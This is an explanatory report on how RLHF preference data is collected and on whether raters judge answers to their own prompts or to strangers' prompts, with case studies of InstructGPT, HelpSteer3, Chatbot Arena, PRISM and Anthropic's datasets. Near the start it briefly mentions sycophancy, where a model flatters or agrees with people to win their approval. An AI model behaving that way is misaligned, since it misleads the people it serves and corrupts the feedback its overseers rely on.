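# First-person and third-party judgment in human feedback for language models

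## How human comparisons are collected, and who is judging for whom

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks one. Developers gather thousands of these choices, fit a statistical model to them, and use that model to train the language model to give the kinds of answers people tend to pick. The person choosing may have made the request themselves, or may be a paid worker who is judging answers to a stranger's request and will never use either one. Developers call both kinds of record "preference data" and process them with the same formula.

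Whether the person who writes a request should also judge the responses is an open question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions one reason to use a different judge, which is that people may reward a model for flattering or agreeing with them. Researchers call this behavior in a model sycophancy.

Human judgment matters most where nothing else can settle which answer is better. A program can check the result of a mathematics problem, but as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, no program can verify a story's creativity, pace or plot in the same way. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. Nobody can look up which poem is better, as they could look up the answer to "Who is the president of the United States?"

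### From a choice to a score

A prompt is the text a person gives the model, such as a question, an instruction, or a whole conversation up to that point. One or more models then produce two or more candidate answers. A comparison is a record that someone chose one of these answers over another. If a person ranks four answers from best to worst, the ranking contains six comparisons.

Collections differ in how much people can express about each comparison. Wang and colleagues offered six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, plus an option for cases where neither response was valid. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also let people mark how strongly they favored an answer, but dropped the comparisons with the weakest mark and counted the rest as equal wins.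 An answer wins only relative to the other one shown, so, as Lambert notes, both may be wrong and the less wrong one can still win.

The comparisons then go into a reward model. This is a model, usually itself built from a language model, that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the answer's score. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

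P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance, two points higher 88%, and three points higher 95%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

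Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winning answer. If the model scored the winner two points above the loser, the penalty is about 0.13 and the scores change little. If it scored the winner two points below, the penalty is about 2.13 and the program changes the scores much more. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

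The language model then answers many prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. An optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

The formula takes only a prompt, some answers and the winning answer as inputs. It has no term for who chose the winner, on whose behalf, or what question that person was asked.

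### Asker and rater

The asker is the person who wrote the prompt and whom the answer should serve. The rater is the person who compares or scores the answers. A judgment is first-person if the rater is also the asker, and third-party if someone else wrote the prompt. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) uses these labels in HALIE, its framework for evaluating how people work with language models, to mark whose perspective an evaluation reflects.

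A judgment is "first-person" if the rater wrote the prompt. People may also assume that the rater had a real use for the answer and was asked which answer they wanted, but the label doesn't establish either.

Whether a prompt came from a real need is a separate question from whether the person who wrote it judged the replies. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers to hold conversations with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The workers wrote their own prompts, so their judgments are first-person, but they were doing a job, and a worker who asked for a packing list may have had no trip planned. Wang and colleagues used prompts from logs of ordinary people's conversations with chatbots. Many of those people presumably needed something, but hired specialists judged the replies. Often nobody can tell whether a prompt came from a real need. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and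 colleagues (2024) describe a public website where visitors type any prompt they like and vote between two anonymous answers. Some visitors probably have a problem to solve and others have come to try out the models, but the votes don't show which visitors are which.

The question put to raters varies just as much. Some researchers ask raters what they prefer, while others give them a criterion to apply regardless of what they like. Bai and colleagues told some of their crowdworkers to choose the "more helpful and honest" reply, and told others, whose task was to provoke the model into bad behavior, to choose the more harmful one. Raters who follow the second instruction give a first-person judgment, but it clearly doesn't express what they want. Even when the criterion is a positive one, such as quality, a rater's judgment can differ from what they like. Lee and colleagues give the example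 of readers who dislike a certain kind of story but still think it good. In contrast, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gave raters no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

Some researchers ask raters to make predictions about other people. In *ComPO* (2024), annotators judged which of two responses would get more upvotes in a particular online community. In *Beyond the Binary* (2024), they estimated how ten users would split between two answers. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a user and a coding prompt, then chose the response that better served that user. They were told explicitly that correctness was not the criterion. By contrast, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) picked the answer they themselves "would prefer to receive". All four studies produce either a record of one answer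 being chosen over another or data that can be reduced to one.

### A speech for a seventieth birthday

Suppose Ruth gives a language model the prompt "Write a short speech for my dad's 70th birthday." The model returns two drafts. Draft A takes about a minute to read aloud and is mostly jokes about getting old. Draft B takes about two minutes, thanks her father for his patience, leaves gaps for names and a family memory, and ends with a toast.

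Ruth knows that her father squirms when people praise him and that her brother is already giving the sentimental speech. The party will be twelve people around a kitchen table, and she gets nervous and wants to sit down quickly. She picks draft A within seconds. The prompt contains none of these facts. Such a prompt is underspecified, meaning that its best answer depends on things about the asker that it doesn't state.

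Now a stranger, paid to compare answers, sees the same line of text and the same two drafts.

Asked "Which do you prefer?", the stranger picks draft A because they enjoy dry humor and find draft B a little too sentimental. But the question is ambiguous. The stranger could answer as a reader who wants to be amused, or as a son or daughter who imagines reading the speech to their own father, and someone who picks A from the first perspective might well pick B from the second.

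When asked "Which is more helpful?", the stranger thinks about what a person needs from a draft. The stranger picks Draft B because it has a beginning and an end, and its gaps show where the personal material should go, while Draft A could be about anybody's father. The stranger doesn't like Draft B any more than before.

The question "Which would the asker prefer?" requires the stranger to guess about Ruth without even knowing whether the asker is a woman. The word "short" favors A, but most people at a parent's seventieth birthday probably want some warmth, which favors B, so the stranger marks a tie. If the form doesn't allow ties, the stranger has to imagine the typical person who asks for such a speech, and the resulting comparison describes that imagined person's preference.

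One stranger has now given three verdicts on the same pair, choosing A, B and a tie. The first matches Ruth's choice, but for a reason that has nothing to do with her father, and a file of comparisons would show only that the two agreed. If her brother had backed out of his speech, Ruth would have wanted draft B, but the stranger's verdicts would have been the same because nothing on the stranger's screen would have changed.

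Instructions to raters often blend these questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. For the final evaluations, they told raters to follow the user's intention, to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness, and in borderline cases to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive" from an assistant. A rater comparing Ruth's two drafts could reach a different verdict depending on which of these instructions they applied.

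The clearest experiment on how wording affects raters used routes in a driving game rather than text answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short routes, where each move loses a point, each coin earns one and the goal earns fifty. The route that collected more points is sometimes not the one that shows better decisions, and a rater can favor either. When the researchers changed only the question, choices shifted toward the standard they intended, but the effect was statistically significant only for some standards in some versions of the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues agree with earlier researchers who regard RLHF judgments as survey answers, which depend partly on how the question is asked, rather than as measurements of a stable underlying preference.

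There is less evidence for text. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a survey in which 15 people gave ratings under wordings that differed only superficially. Two of them (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more at least once on a hundred-point scale. The sample is too small to establish a rate. The survey also concerns rewordings that keep the same meaning, so any shift is noise. The questions about Ruth's speech differ in meaning, so a rater who answers them differently is being consistent.

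The main collections combine authorship, use and wording in different ways. Few record whether a prompt's writer needed the answer, so readers can usually only infer this from where the prompts came from.

| Collection | Who wrote the prompt? | Did the writer have a real use for the answer? | What did the rater have to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Mostly customers, not the rater | Probably, in many cases | A blend of the user's intention, set criteria and what the rater would rather receive |
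| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | Chatbot users, not the rater | Probably, in many cases | Which response is better, under written guidelines |
| Helpfulness data (Bai and colleagues) | The rater | Not required | Which reply is more helpful and honest |
| Red-teaming data (Bai and colleagues) | The rater | No, the task was to provoke harm | Which reply is more harmful |
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | The rater | Not required | How good each answer is, from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines |
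| Chatbot Arena (Chiang and colleagues) | The rater | Unknown, varies by visitor | Which answer the visitor prefers |
| Described users (*From Feelings to Metrics*) | Not the rater | No, the user is only a description | Which response better serves the described user |

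## Judging answers to other people's prompts

Ruth types her prompt into a chatbot, and the operator logs it. Later, a developer samples prompts from the log and removes duplicates and anything that could identify a person. The developer also leaves out anything else the log might have revealed, such as what Ruth did with the draft she got. One or more models write new answers. Then, quite possibly after her father's party, a paid stranger reads the prompt, the answers and some instructions, works out what Ruth probably wanted, and ranks the answers according to the instructions.

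The hard part is working out what the asker was after. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) describes the problem with probabilities. Let q be the prompt, a an answer, and θ (theta) whatever the asker wants, including the parts they haven't written down. U(θ, q, a) measures how well the answer serves somebody who wants θ. A rater who can't see θ can at best rank answers by their average value over all the people who might have sent that prompt:

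V(q, a) = Σ P(θ | q) × U(θ, q, a)

The sum runs over everything the asker might want. Suppose seven in ten people who type Ruth's sentence want a warm speech and three in ten want a funny one, and a draft scores 1 for people who want that kind of speech and 0 for everyone else. Draft B, the warm one, then averages 0.7, and draft A, the funny one, averages 0.3. A careful rater picks B because it suits most askers, even though Ruth wants a funny speech.

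Raters can also misjudge what proportion of users want each kind of answer. If they come from a place where birthday speeches are always jokes, they will pick A, the funny speech, for everybody. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* warns that what raters believe users want, given a prompt, may not match what users want. Hiring more raters from the same place doesn't correct this error.

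### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, is long out of use, but its developers documented each of these steps. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers tried out models by hand. Whenever a customer switched to an InstructGPT model, an alert warned that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers left out prompts from customers' finished products, where consent was harder to get. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another, kept at most 200 per customer, and filtered the training prompts for personal information. That last filter protected customers but probably removed some of the prompts in which askers had said the most about themselves.

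The raters, whom OpenAI called labelers, wrote some prompts too. Customers seldom gave plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3 model, so OpenAI needed another source of instructions to train the first InstructGPT. Some of the raters' prompts were arbitrary tasks. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples of a query and its response. Still others were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. A separate worker first rewrote these applications as vague, high-level tasks so that nobody could recognize an applicant. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model. Raters wrote the other 6,623, about a fifth, without needing the answers themselves.

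A rater saw between four and nine answers to each prompt. They scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked the whole set. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The researchers encouraged raters to mark ties between answers of similar quality but dropped the ties before training the reward model, so the model learned nothing from a tie that a rater marked because they couldn't tell which answer the customer would want.

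OpenAI screened candidates before hiring about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgments on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. None of these tests compared a candidate's ranking with the view of the person who had written the prompt.

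Ouyang and colleagues told raters to do their best to infer what the user intended and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Under the more detailed instructions for the final evaluations, a helpful answer addressed the question people meant to ask, even if they had asked it badly, and didn't assume that "football" meant the American game. If an instruction was too confusing, a good answer was a request for clarification. Answers also weren't supposed to invent circumstances. For example, a polite reply to an email shouldn't claim that the sender is busy this week but free next weekend, though a letter to Socrates can include invented details. By that standard, a birthday speech that leaves a gap for a family memory is better than one that makes up a memory.

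Raters put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The published results were therefore based largely on different priorities from those the reward model learned.

Raters took edge cases to a shared chat room, where the researchers answered their questions. This probably made the rankings more uniform, since one answer could settle the same question for many raters. But no customers took part, so the researchers could only say what they thought a customer would want.

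In one case, the researchers stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because this took too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. Raters instead marked narrower features visible in the text itself, such as violent content or insults to a protected group.

### Whom InstructGPT was aligned to

Ouyang and colleagues name several groups whose wishes the trained model reflects. The first is the raters, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues call the raters' rankings preferences, though that may not be the right word, and add that the rankings depended on the instructions, on who gave the instructions, and on the raters being paid. The second group is the researchers, who wrote the instructions and ruled on the edge cases.

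Customers' prompts determined which tasks the model practiced, but customers had no say in which answers raters preferred. Many were building products for other people, whose interests could differ from theirs. For example, a company might want a model that keeps users on its platform as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what the users want. Ouyang and colleagues concede that raters "don't have visibility into the contexts" in which a prompt or an answer will appear, and that a rater's reading of a prompt may differ from what its author intended.

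The customers did not represent the public either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their method can align a model to a particular reference group for a particular application, not that raters, researchers or customers are the right group. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) later distinguished raters who stand in for a system's designers from raters who supply evidence about something else, a distinction that affects what a developer may claim.

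Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, to save money. If that contractor misread a prompt, the misreading went straight into the training data.

### HelpSteer3-Preference and the three closest scores

Later datasets address that weakness by having several people judge each item. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia built HelpSteer3-Preference from two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and ShareGPT, and had 17 models write the answers. The dataset holds about 40,000 items, and developers still train on it.

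Many of the items are longer conversations, which lost more of their original context than a single prompt would. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced its earlier replies with new ones from other models and showed raters only the new ones. An asker's second message, which might have been a complaint about ChatGPT's first reply, now follows a reply the asker never saw. Wang and colleagues read about a hundred of these rebuilt conversations and concluded that unnatural ones were rare.

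The guidelines leave little to a rater's taste. Raters score each answer on five scales and then compare the two, giving most weight to overall helpfulness, then to correctness, then to clarity. Length and complexity may only break ties, and if the answers still seem equal, the rater should slightly favor the shorter one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) also began with prompts that its raters hadn't written, but told them to rely solely on their own opinions and personal preferences. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), protocols often leave the criteria vague, especially when the raters are experts, and rely on the reward model to learn them from the judgments.

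Three to five people judge each HelpSteer3 item independently. Each picks one of six grades, which the researchers convert to scores from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. If anyone marks both answers as invalid, the researchers discard the item. Otherwise they keep the three scores closest to one another. They discard the item if those three span more than two points, and otherwise average them and round to the nearest whole number. Items that come out at zero stay in the published data, but the researchers don't train the reward model on them.

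Suppose five raters compare Ruth's drafts, with draft A shown first, and give scores of +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3. The closest three scores, +2, +2 and +1, average 1.67, which rounds to +2, a result in favor of draft B. The two raters who chose draft A have no effect on it. They may have been careless or had a father like Ruth's. The rule uses only the distance between scores, so it can't distinguish these cases, and with five raters it always discards two scores.

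Other items are excluded entirely because the raters disagree too much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024), which used the same rule on an earlier dataset, gives the example of scores of −3, −1, +2 and +3. The closest three span four points, so the item is excluded. The stated reason for excluding such items from HelpSteer3 is that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. A rater who missed something has made a mistake, but on a subjective task the askers themselves would want different things, and excluding the item removes evidence of that.

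The rule has a large effect on measured agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. The raw scores had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest scores and dropping the 10% of items with too wide a spread raised it to 0.843, and dropping the items that averaged zero (22% of those left) raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3's published figure is 0.890, also after filtering. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) makes the general objection that a dataset can reach a high agreement score by removing the people or labels that diverge. A kappa of 0.890 shows that the retained ratings are consistent, but not that strangers mostly agree about what an asker wants.

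Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the unfiltered ratings of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, to see what such filters remove. Raters diverged on 24% of the pairs, not counting cases where the differences were all slight. Three of the researchers then noted the likely causes of 50 of these disagreements, often more than one for each. Length played a part in 44%, formatting in 32%, errors in 24%, and an underspecified prompt in 22%. One such prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which refers to a type of database software. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other showed a command line and waited for input. The sample is small and the researchers were inferring other people's reasons, but their results suggest that the filters remove a good deal besides errors.

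An unusual asker's preference can therefore be lost if the rule drops the raters who read the prompt as the asker meant it, or drops the item. The worst case is probably when nobody on the panel thinks of a father who is uncomfortable with praise. All five raters then choose draft B, and no averaging rule could recover Ruth's choice from their scores.

Raters comparing two answers have to pick a winner or call a tie, even when they like both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have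 had at least two answers with majority approval. The individual cases are more persuasive. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may reasonably say 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

### What changes when raters know more about the asker

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when raters get some of the missing facts. The study started with 3,580 prompts from five collections used to evaluate language models, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o sorted the prompts by type, and a prompt could have more than one type. It classed 76% as open-ended, so that many different detailed answers would do. About 19% were subjective, and 18% lacked information that any answer would need, as in "What is the best team in the league?" Only 2% were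 ambiguous in the narrow sense of having two or more distinct meanings, and 27% called for one specific answer.

The researchers then used three language models to label whether each prompt needed more context. All three labeled 1,881 prompts, or 53%, as needing it. InstructGPT's raters had marked only about 8% of their training prompts as ambiguous. The two figures don't conflict, because the prompts and the questions were different. A rater can fully understand a prompt, such as Ruth's request for a short birthday speech, and still lack the facts needed to choose between two answers.

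For each of the 1,881 prompts, language models wrote follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. A request for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland led to questions about budget, preferred activities and traveling companions, and the possible budgets were "Economy", "Mid-range" and "Luxury". The researchers kept only the questions that all three models considered important, on average about nine per prompt. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the answers described a consistent person. When 251 people checked a sample covering 154 prompts, majorities judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

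The main experiment compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the judges saw the context, meaning the invented asker's details. In the second, only the judges saw it. In the third, both did. Three people judged the answers to each of 100 prompts for every pair and condition, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Judges who saw the context checked whether each answer met each of the asker's requirements before giving an overall verdict. Five language models also judged the answers to the full set of prompts.

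Context made the judges agree more often. Malaviya and colleagues measured the share of judges who sided with the majority on each prompt. Without context, this share was between 66% and 71% for human judges, so a typical panel split two to one. It rose by 3 to 5 points when only the judges had context, and by 3 to 9 points when the models had it too. Of these six increases, only the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B, with context for both models and judges, was statistically significant. Among the AI judges, every increase was significant, and the largest was about 11 points.

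The leading model also changed. Each cell below gives the percentage of prompts won by the first model, then the percentage won by the second. The rest were ties.

| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 – 49 | 41 – 51 | 53 – 33 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | AI models | 39 – 53 | 54 – 46 | 68 – 32 |
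| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 – 38 | 46 – 36 | 56 – 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | AI models | 47 – 47 | 45 – 55 | 75 – 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 – 54 | 37 – 50 | 49 – 34 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | AI models | 55 – 39 | 47 – 53 | 64 – 36 |

The middle condition matters most for third-party judgment because the judges see context about the asker but the models still answer the prompt alone. With human judges, this context never changed which model was ahead. The leader changed in two of the three pairs only when the models also saw the context and wrote different answers, so those reversals partly measure how well each model used the extra facts. The human evidence that context changes verdicts on the same answers is therefore weaker than the finding of flipped rankings suggests. AI judges were more sensitive, and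 giving context to them alone reversed two of the pairs and broke the near-tie in the third. Win rates can also stay the same when individual verdicts change. For example, if context moves ten verdicts toward one model and ten toward the other, the win rates don't change, but twenty askers get a different result.

The judges' written reasons also changed when they had context. The share based on surface features such as style, tone or length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and more reasons concerned whether the answer was relevant, correct or complete. This suggests that raters who don't know what an asker needs rely partly on surface features.

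Malaviya and colleagues also studied which people a model's default answers suit. GPT-4o answered prompts without any context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of asker. The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also seemed to fit Western cultural settings, middle-to-high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults better than the alternatives. The researchers are cautious about this result. When people rated 75 prompts as a check, their ratings correlated with the AI ratings at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is shaky. The study also doesn't show that third-party ratings caused the pattern, which could equally come from the model's pretraining text.

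Malaviya and colleagues show that giving strangers more information about an asker can make their judgments more consistent. But the askers in the study were all invented, and the researchers didn't ask any of the people who wrote the prompts, so the study can't show whether the extra information brought the judgments closer to what those people wanted.

A model could get the missing facts by asking for them. The guidelines for both InstructGPT and HelpSteer3 allow a clarifying question to be the best reply. But *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) points out that raters who see only one turn may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much over a question that leaves the task unfinished. It proposes that raters answer the question and then judge the model's next response. Models trained on these judgments answered factual questions better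 than models trained on the usual single-turn judgments. With a logged prompt, however, the rater would have to make up the asker's reply.

### Why developers use strangers

One advantage strangers have over askers is that a developer can repeat their judgments. A researcher can show the same item to other people, revise the instructions and try again, or send a disputed case to a specialist. Nobody can rerun Ruth's choice, because it depended on one party and one evening. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, and that a second, unscreened group agreed 77% of the time. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house raters with members of the public on 209 items, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the items and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On most of the rest, one group saw a difference where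 the other saw a tie.

Expertise is a stronger argument for third-party judgment. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether a reply is true. Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science items, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for items in other languages. They encouraged raters to check claims with a search engine and forbade them to use language models. Their guidelines include an example with two answers to a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should choose the first because the asker wanted to know who won. An asker who doesn't know the winner would have to look it up to make that choice.

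The raters' written reasons suggest that they did attend to such things. Words about correctness appeared in 62% of the explanations for science items, against 49% across the whole dataset. A chemist who has never met the asker is probably a better judge of an answer about chemistry than the asker is. But even an expert judging the speech would not know that Ruth's brother is already giving the sentimental one.

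Having several raters per item helps for a similar reason. If one tired rater overlooks a false claim that two others catch, ignoring the outlier improves the data. Wang and colleagues keep only the three closest scores, whatever the cause of the disagreement. This works well when the disagreement comes from mistakes but badly when it comes from differences between askers.

The last advantage of third-party raters is coverage, because they can in principle judge any prompt in a log. WildChat alone holds a million conversations, and to get the original askers' verdicts, a developer would have to find those people and hope they remembered what they had needed. But the HelpSteer3 guidelines instruct raters to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and prompts that contain personal details. The dataset therefore gives the least coverage to prompts where the asker's circumstances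 often matter most.

Data collected this way does improve models. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained three small open models on HelpSteer3 and on synthetic comparisons, in which one language model wrote the prompts and answers and another picked the winners. They estimated that each human-labeled example cost $1.30 and each synthetic one about one cent. Up to $1,000, the human data never did better than synthetic data of the same cost. At $13,000, which buys about 10,000 human-labeled examples, the human data overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Its results were still improving with scale, whereas adding synthetic data had stopped helping after a few hundred dollars. Another language model judged the answers in these tests from the prompts alone, as a human stranger would, so the gains are improvements as judged by a third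 party.

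## Judging answers to one's own prompts

A developer who wants Ruth's own judgment has to ask for it while she is using the chatbot. She sends her prompt, the system writes two replies, and she picks one. In most designs she can then continue the conversation and compare the next pair of replies. For each comparison, the developer stores the conversation so far, the two replies and her choice.

Ruth wrote the prompt herself, so she doesn't have to guess what the asker wants. The kitchen table and her brother's sentimental speech influence her choice of answer, even though she didn't mention them in the prompt.

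When raters judge answers to their own prompts, the developer gives up a good deal of control. The raters decide what the prompts are about, and because each prompt has only one asker, no other asker can correct the mistake if a rater clicks the wrong button.

The meaning of her choice also depends on why she wrote the prompt and what instructions she has. She might visit a public website because she has a real speech to write. She might join a paid study that lets her pick a topic and judge the answers however she likes. Or she might write prompts as a job and judge the answers by her employer's criterion.

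### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena gives visitors free use of many language models in return for their votes. The site suggests no prompts, so visitors supply their own. Two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for either answer or press "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone who can't decide after the first pair of answers can keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that their reputations can't influence it. Chiang and colleagues also filter out conversations that mention the name of a model or its developer.

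The "both are bad" button lets a visitor reject both answers, which an ordinary comparison doesn't allow. The site also uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give each language model a single score for a public ranking, rather than to score each answer as in a reward model.

The site has no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Chiang and colleagues chose votes over grades because they saw no way to get so many people to grade by the same standard. A strict visitor and a generous one might give the same answer very different grades, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

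By January 2024, nine months after the site opened, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so at least 70% ended after a single exchange. Most visitors therefore voted before trying to use the answer for anything. If Ruth voted for the funny draft and it fell flat when she read it aloud that evening, her vote would stay the same.

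The prompts averaged 95 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 19 in the data from Anthropic's paid workers. The greater length may mean that many visitors pasted in code or documents they were working on, although people testing a model's limits also write long prompts.

Since anyone can vote, some people may vote carelessly or try to push a favorite model up the ranking. Chiang and colleagues describe a first attempt to detect unusual voters. They calculate how surprising each new vote is given all earlier votes on the same two models, then combine the results across all of that visitor's votes. Someone who keeps choosing models that most people reject will stand out. However, the calculation uses only the votes, so a person with unusual needs could look much like someone trying to rig the ranking.

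### PRISM

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in November and December 2023. The researchers paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values, and how important they considered qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity in a language model.

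Each participant then held about six conversations, two of each of three types, and chose the type before writing the first prompt. In an unguided conversation, they could talk about anything. In a values-guided one, the researchers asked them to discuss something that was important to them or represented their values, such as work, religion, family or politics. In a controversy-guided one, they had to raise a subject that people in their community, culture or country would disagree about. These instructions steered participants toward contested subjects but let them choose the topic and wording.

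Suppose a participant asks whether grown children should pay for their parents' care. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, each write an answer. The researchers told the models to use at most 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. The participant rates each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software records the position as a score from 1 to 100 but doesn't show the number, because people who see their earlier scores tend to use them as a reference point for later ones.

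The participant then continues the conversation with the model whose answer they rated highest, and the software breaks ties at random. They must continue for at least one more turn, which gives them some reason to choose with care. From the second turn on, the participant rates two answers from that one model. These answers are more alike than the first four, and their scores are closer together. Participants held 8,011 conversations, which averaged 3.4 turns, and scored 68,371 answers.

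Kirk and colleagues give three reasons for using a slider. It encourages people to answer subjectively. It shows how strongly they prefer one answer to another, since scores of 90 and 10 are further apart than scores of 90 and 85. And researchers can convert scores into a ranking, but not the reverse. The slider also has two drawbacks. Placing it takes more thought than picking a winner, which adds noise, and one participant's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. Researchers can avoid the second problem by comparing only the scores that one participant gave to answers to the same prompt.

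Kirk and colleagues call these ratings "contextual preferences", by which they mean only the rating a particular person gave an answer in a particular conversation. Economists have an older term, "revealed preference", for what they infer about people's wants from their choices. That inference rests on assumptions about how wants and choices are connected, and the researchers didn't want to suggest that a slider position satisfies them.

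The survey gave the researchers some reason for caution. After each conversation, participants rated their favorite model's performance on various qualities and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. The two sets of ratings agreed closely, except on safety, but they matched only weakly with the importance participants had given those qualities in the survey. The researchers suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may have caused the gap. For example, someone who values factual accuracy in general may still choose a warmer answer when all four seem accurate enough.

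PRISM participants had no guidelines to follow, so their ratings reflect their own judgment rather than a company's rules. But many of them probably didn't need an answer. Someone who asks about parents' care because a study requested a controversial topic may already have a firm opinion. They can judge very well whether an answer treats that opinion fairly, but they have no practical problem for the answer to solve.

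### Paid workers and set criteria

Anthropic's 2022 collection was one of the first large ones in which the same people wrote the prompts and compared the answers. Bai and colleagues hired workers through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online tasks, and through Upwork, where it was easier to pay by the hour. The workers could ask for help with any task that could be done in text. Each conversation continued from whichever reply the worker chose as more helpful and honest, a criterion Anthropic supplied. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The collection contained about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, plus 44,000 from a separate task in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies.

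OpenAI had selected its raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, but Bai and colleagues selected workers by how they wrote. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of the replies, and the workers' writing was easier to check than their judgment. They identified the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data at that point, and looked at how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

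A message to selected workers suggested things to try, such as having the model summarize a text in exactly two bullet points, or asking it "Who are you?" and encouraging it to admit that it was an AI. It also suggested requesting a very concise answer and rewarding the model for giving one. A worker who followed this last suggestion would choose the shorter reply because it obeyed the request, whether or not they had any use for a short one.

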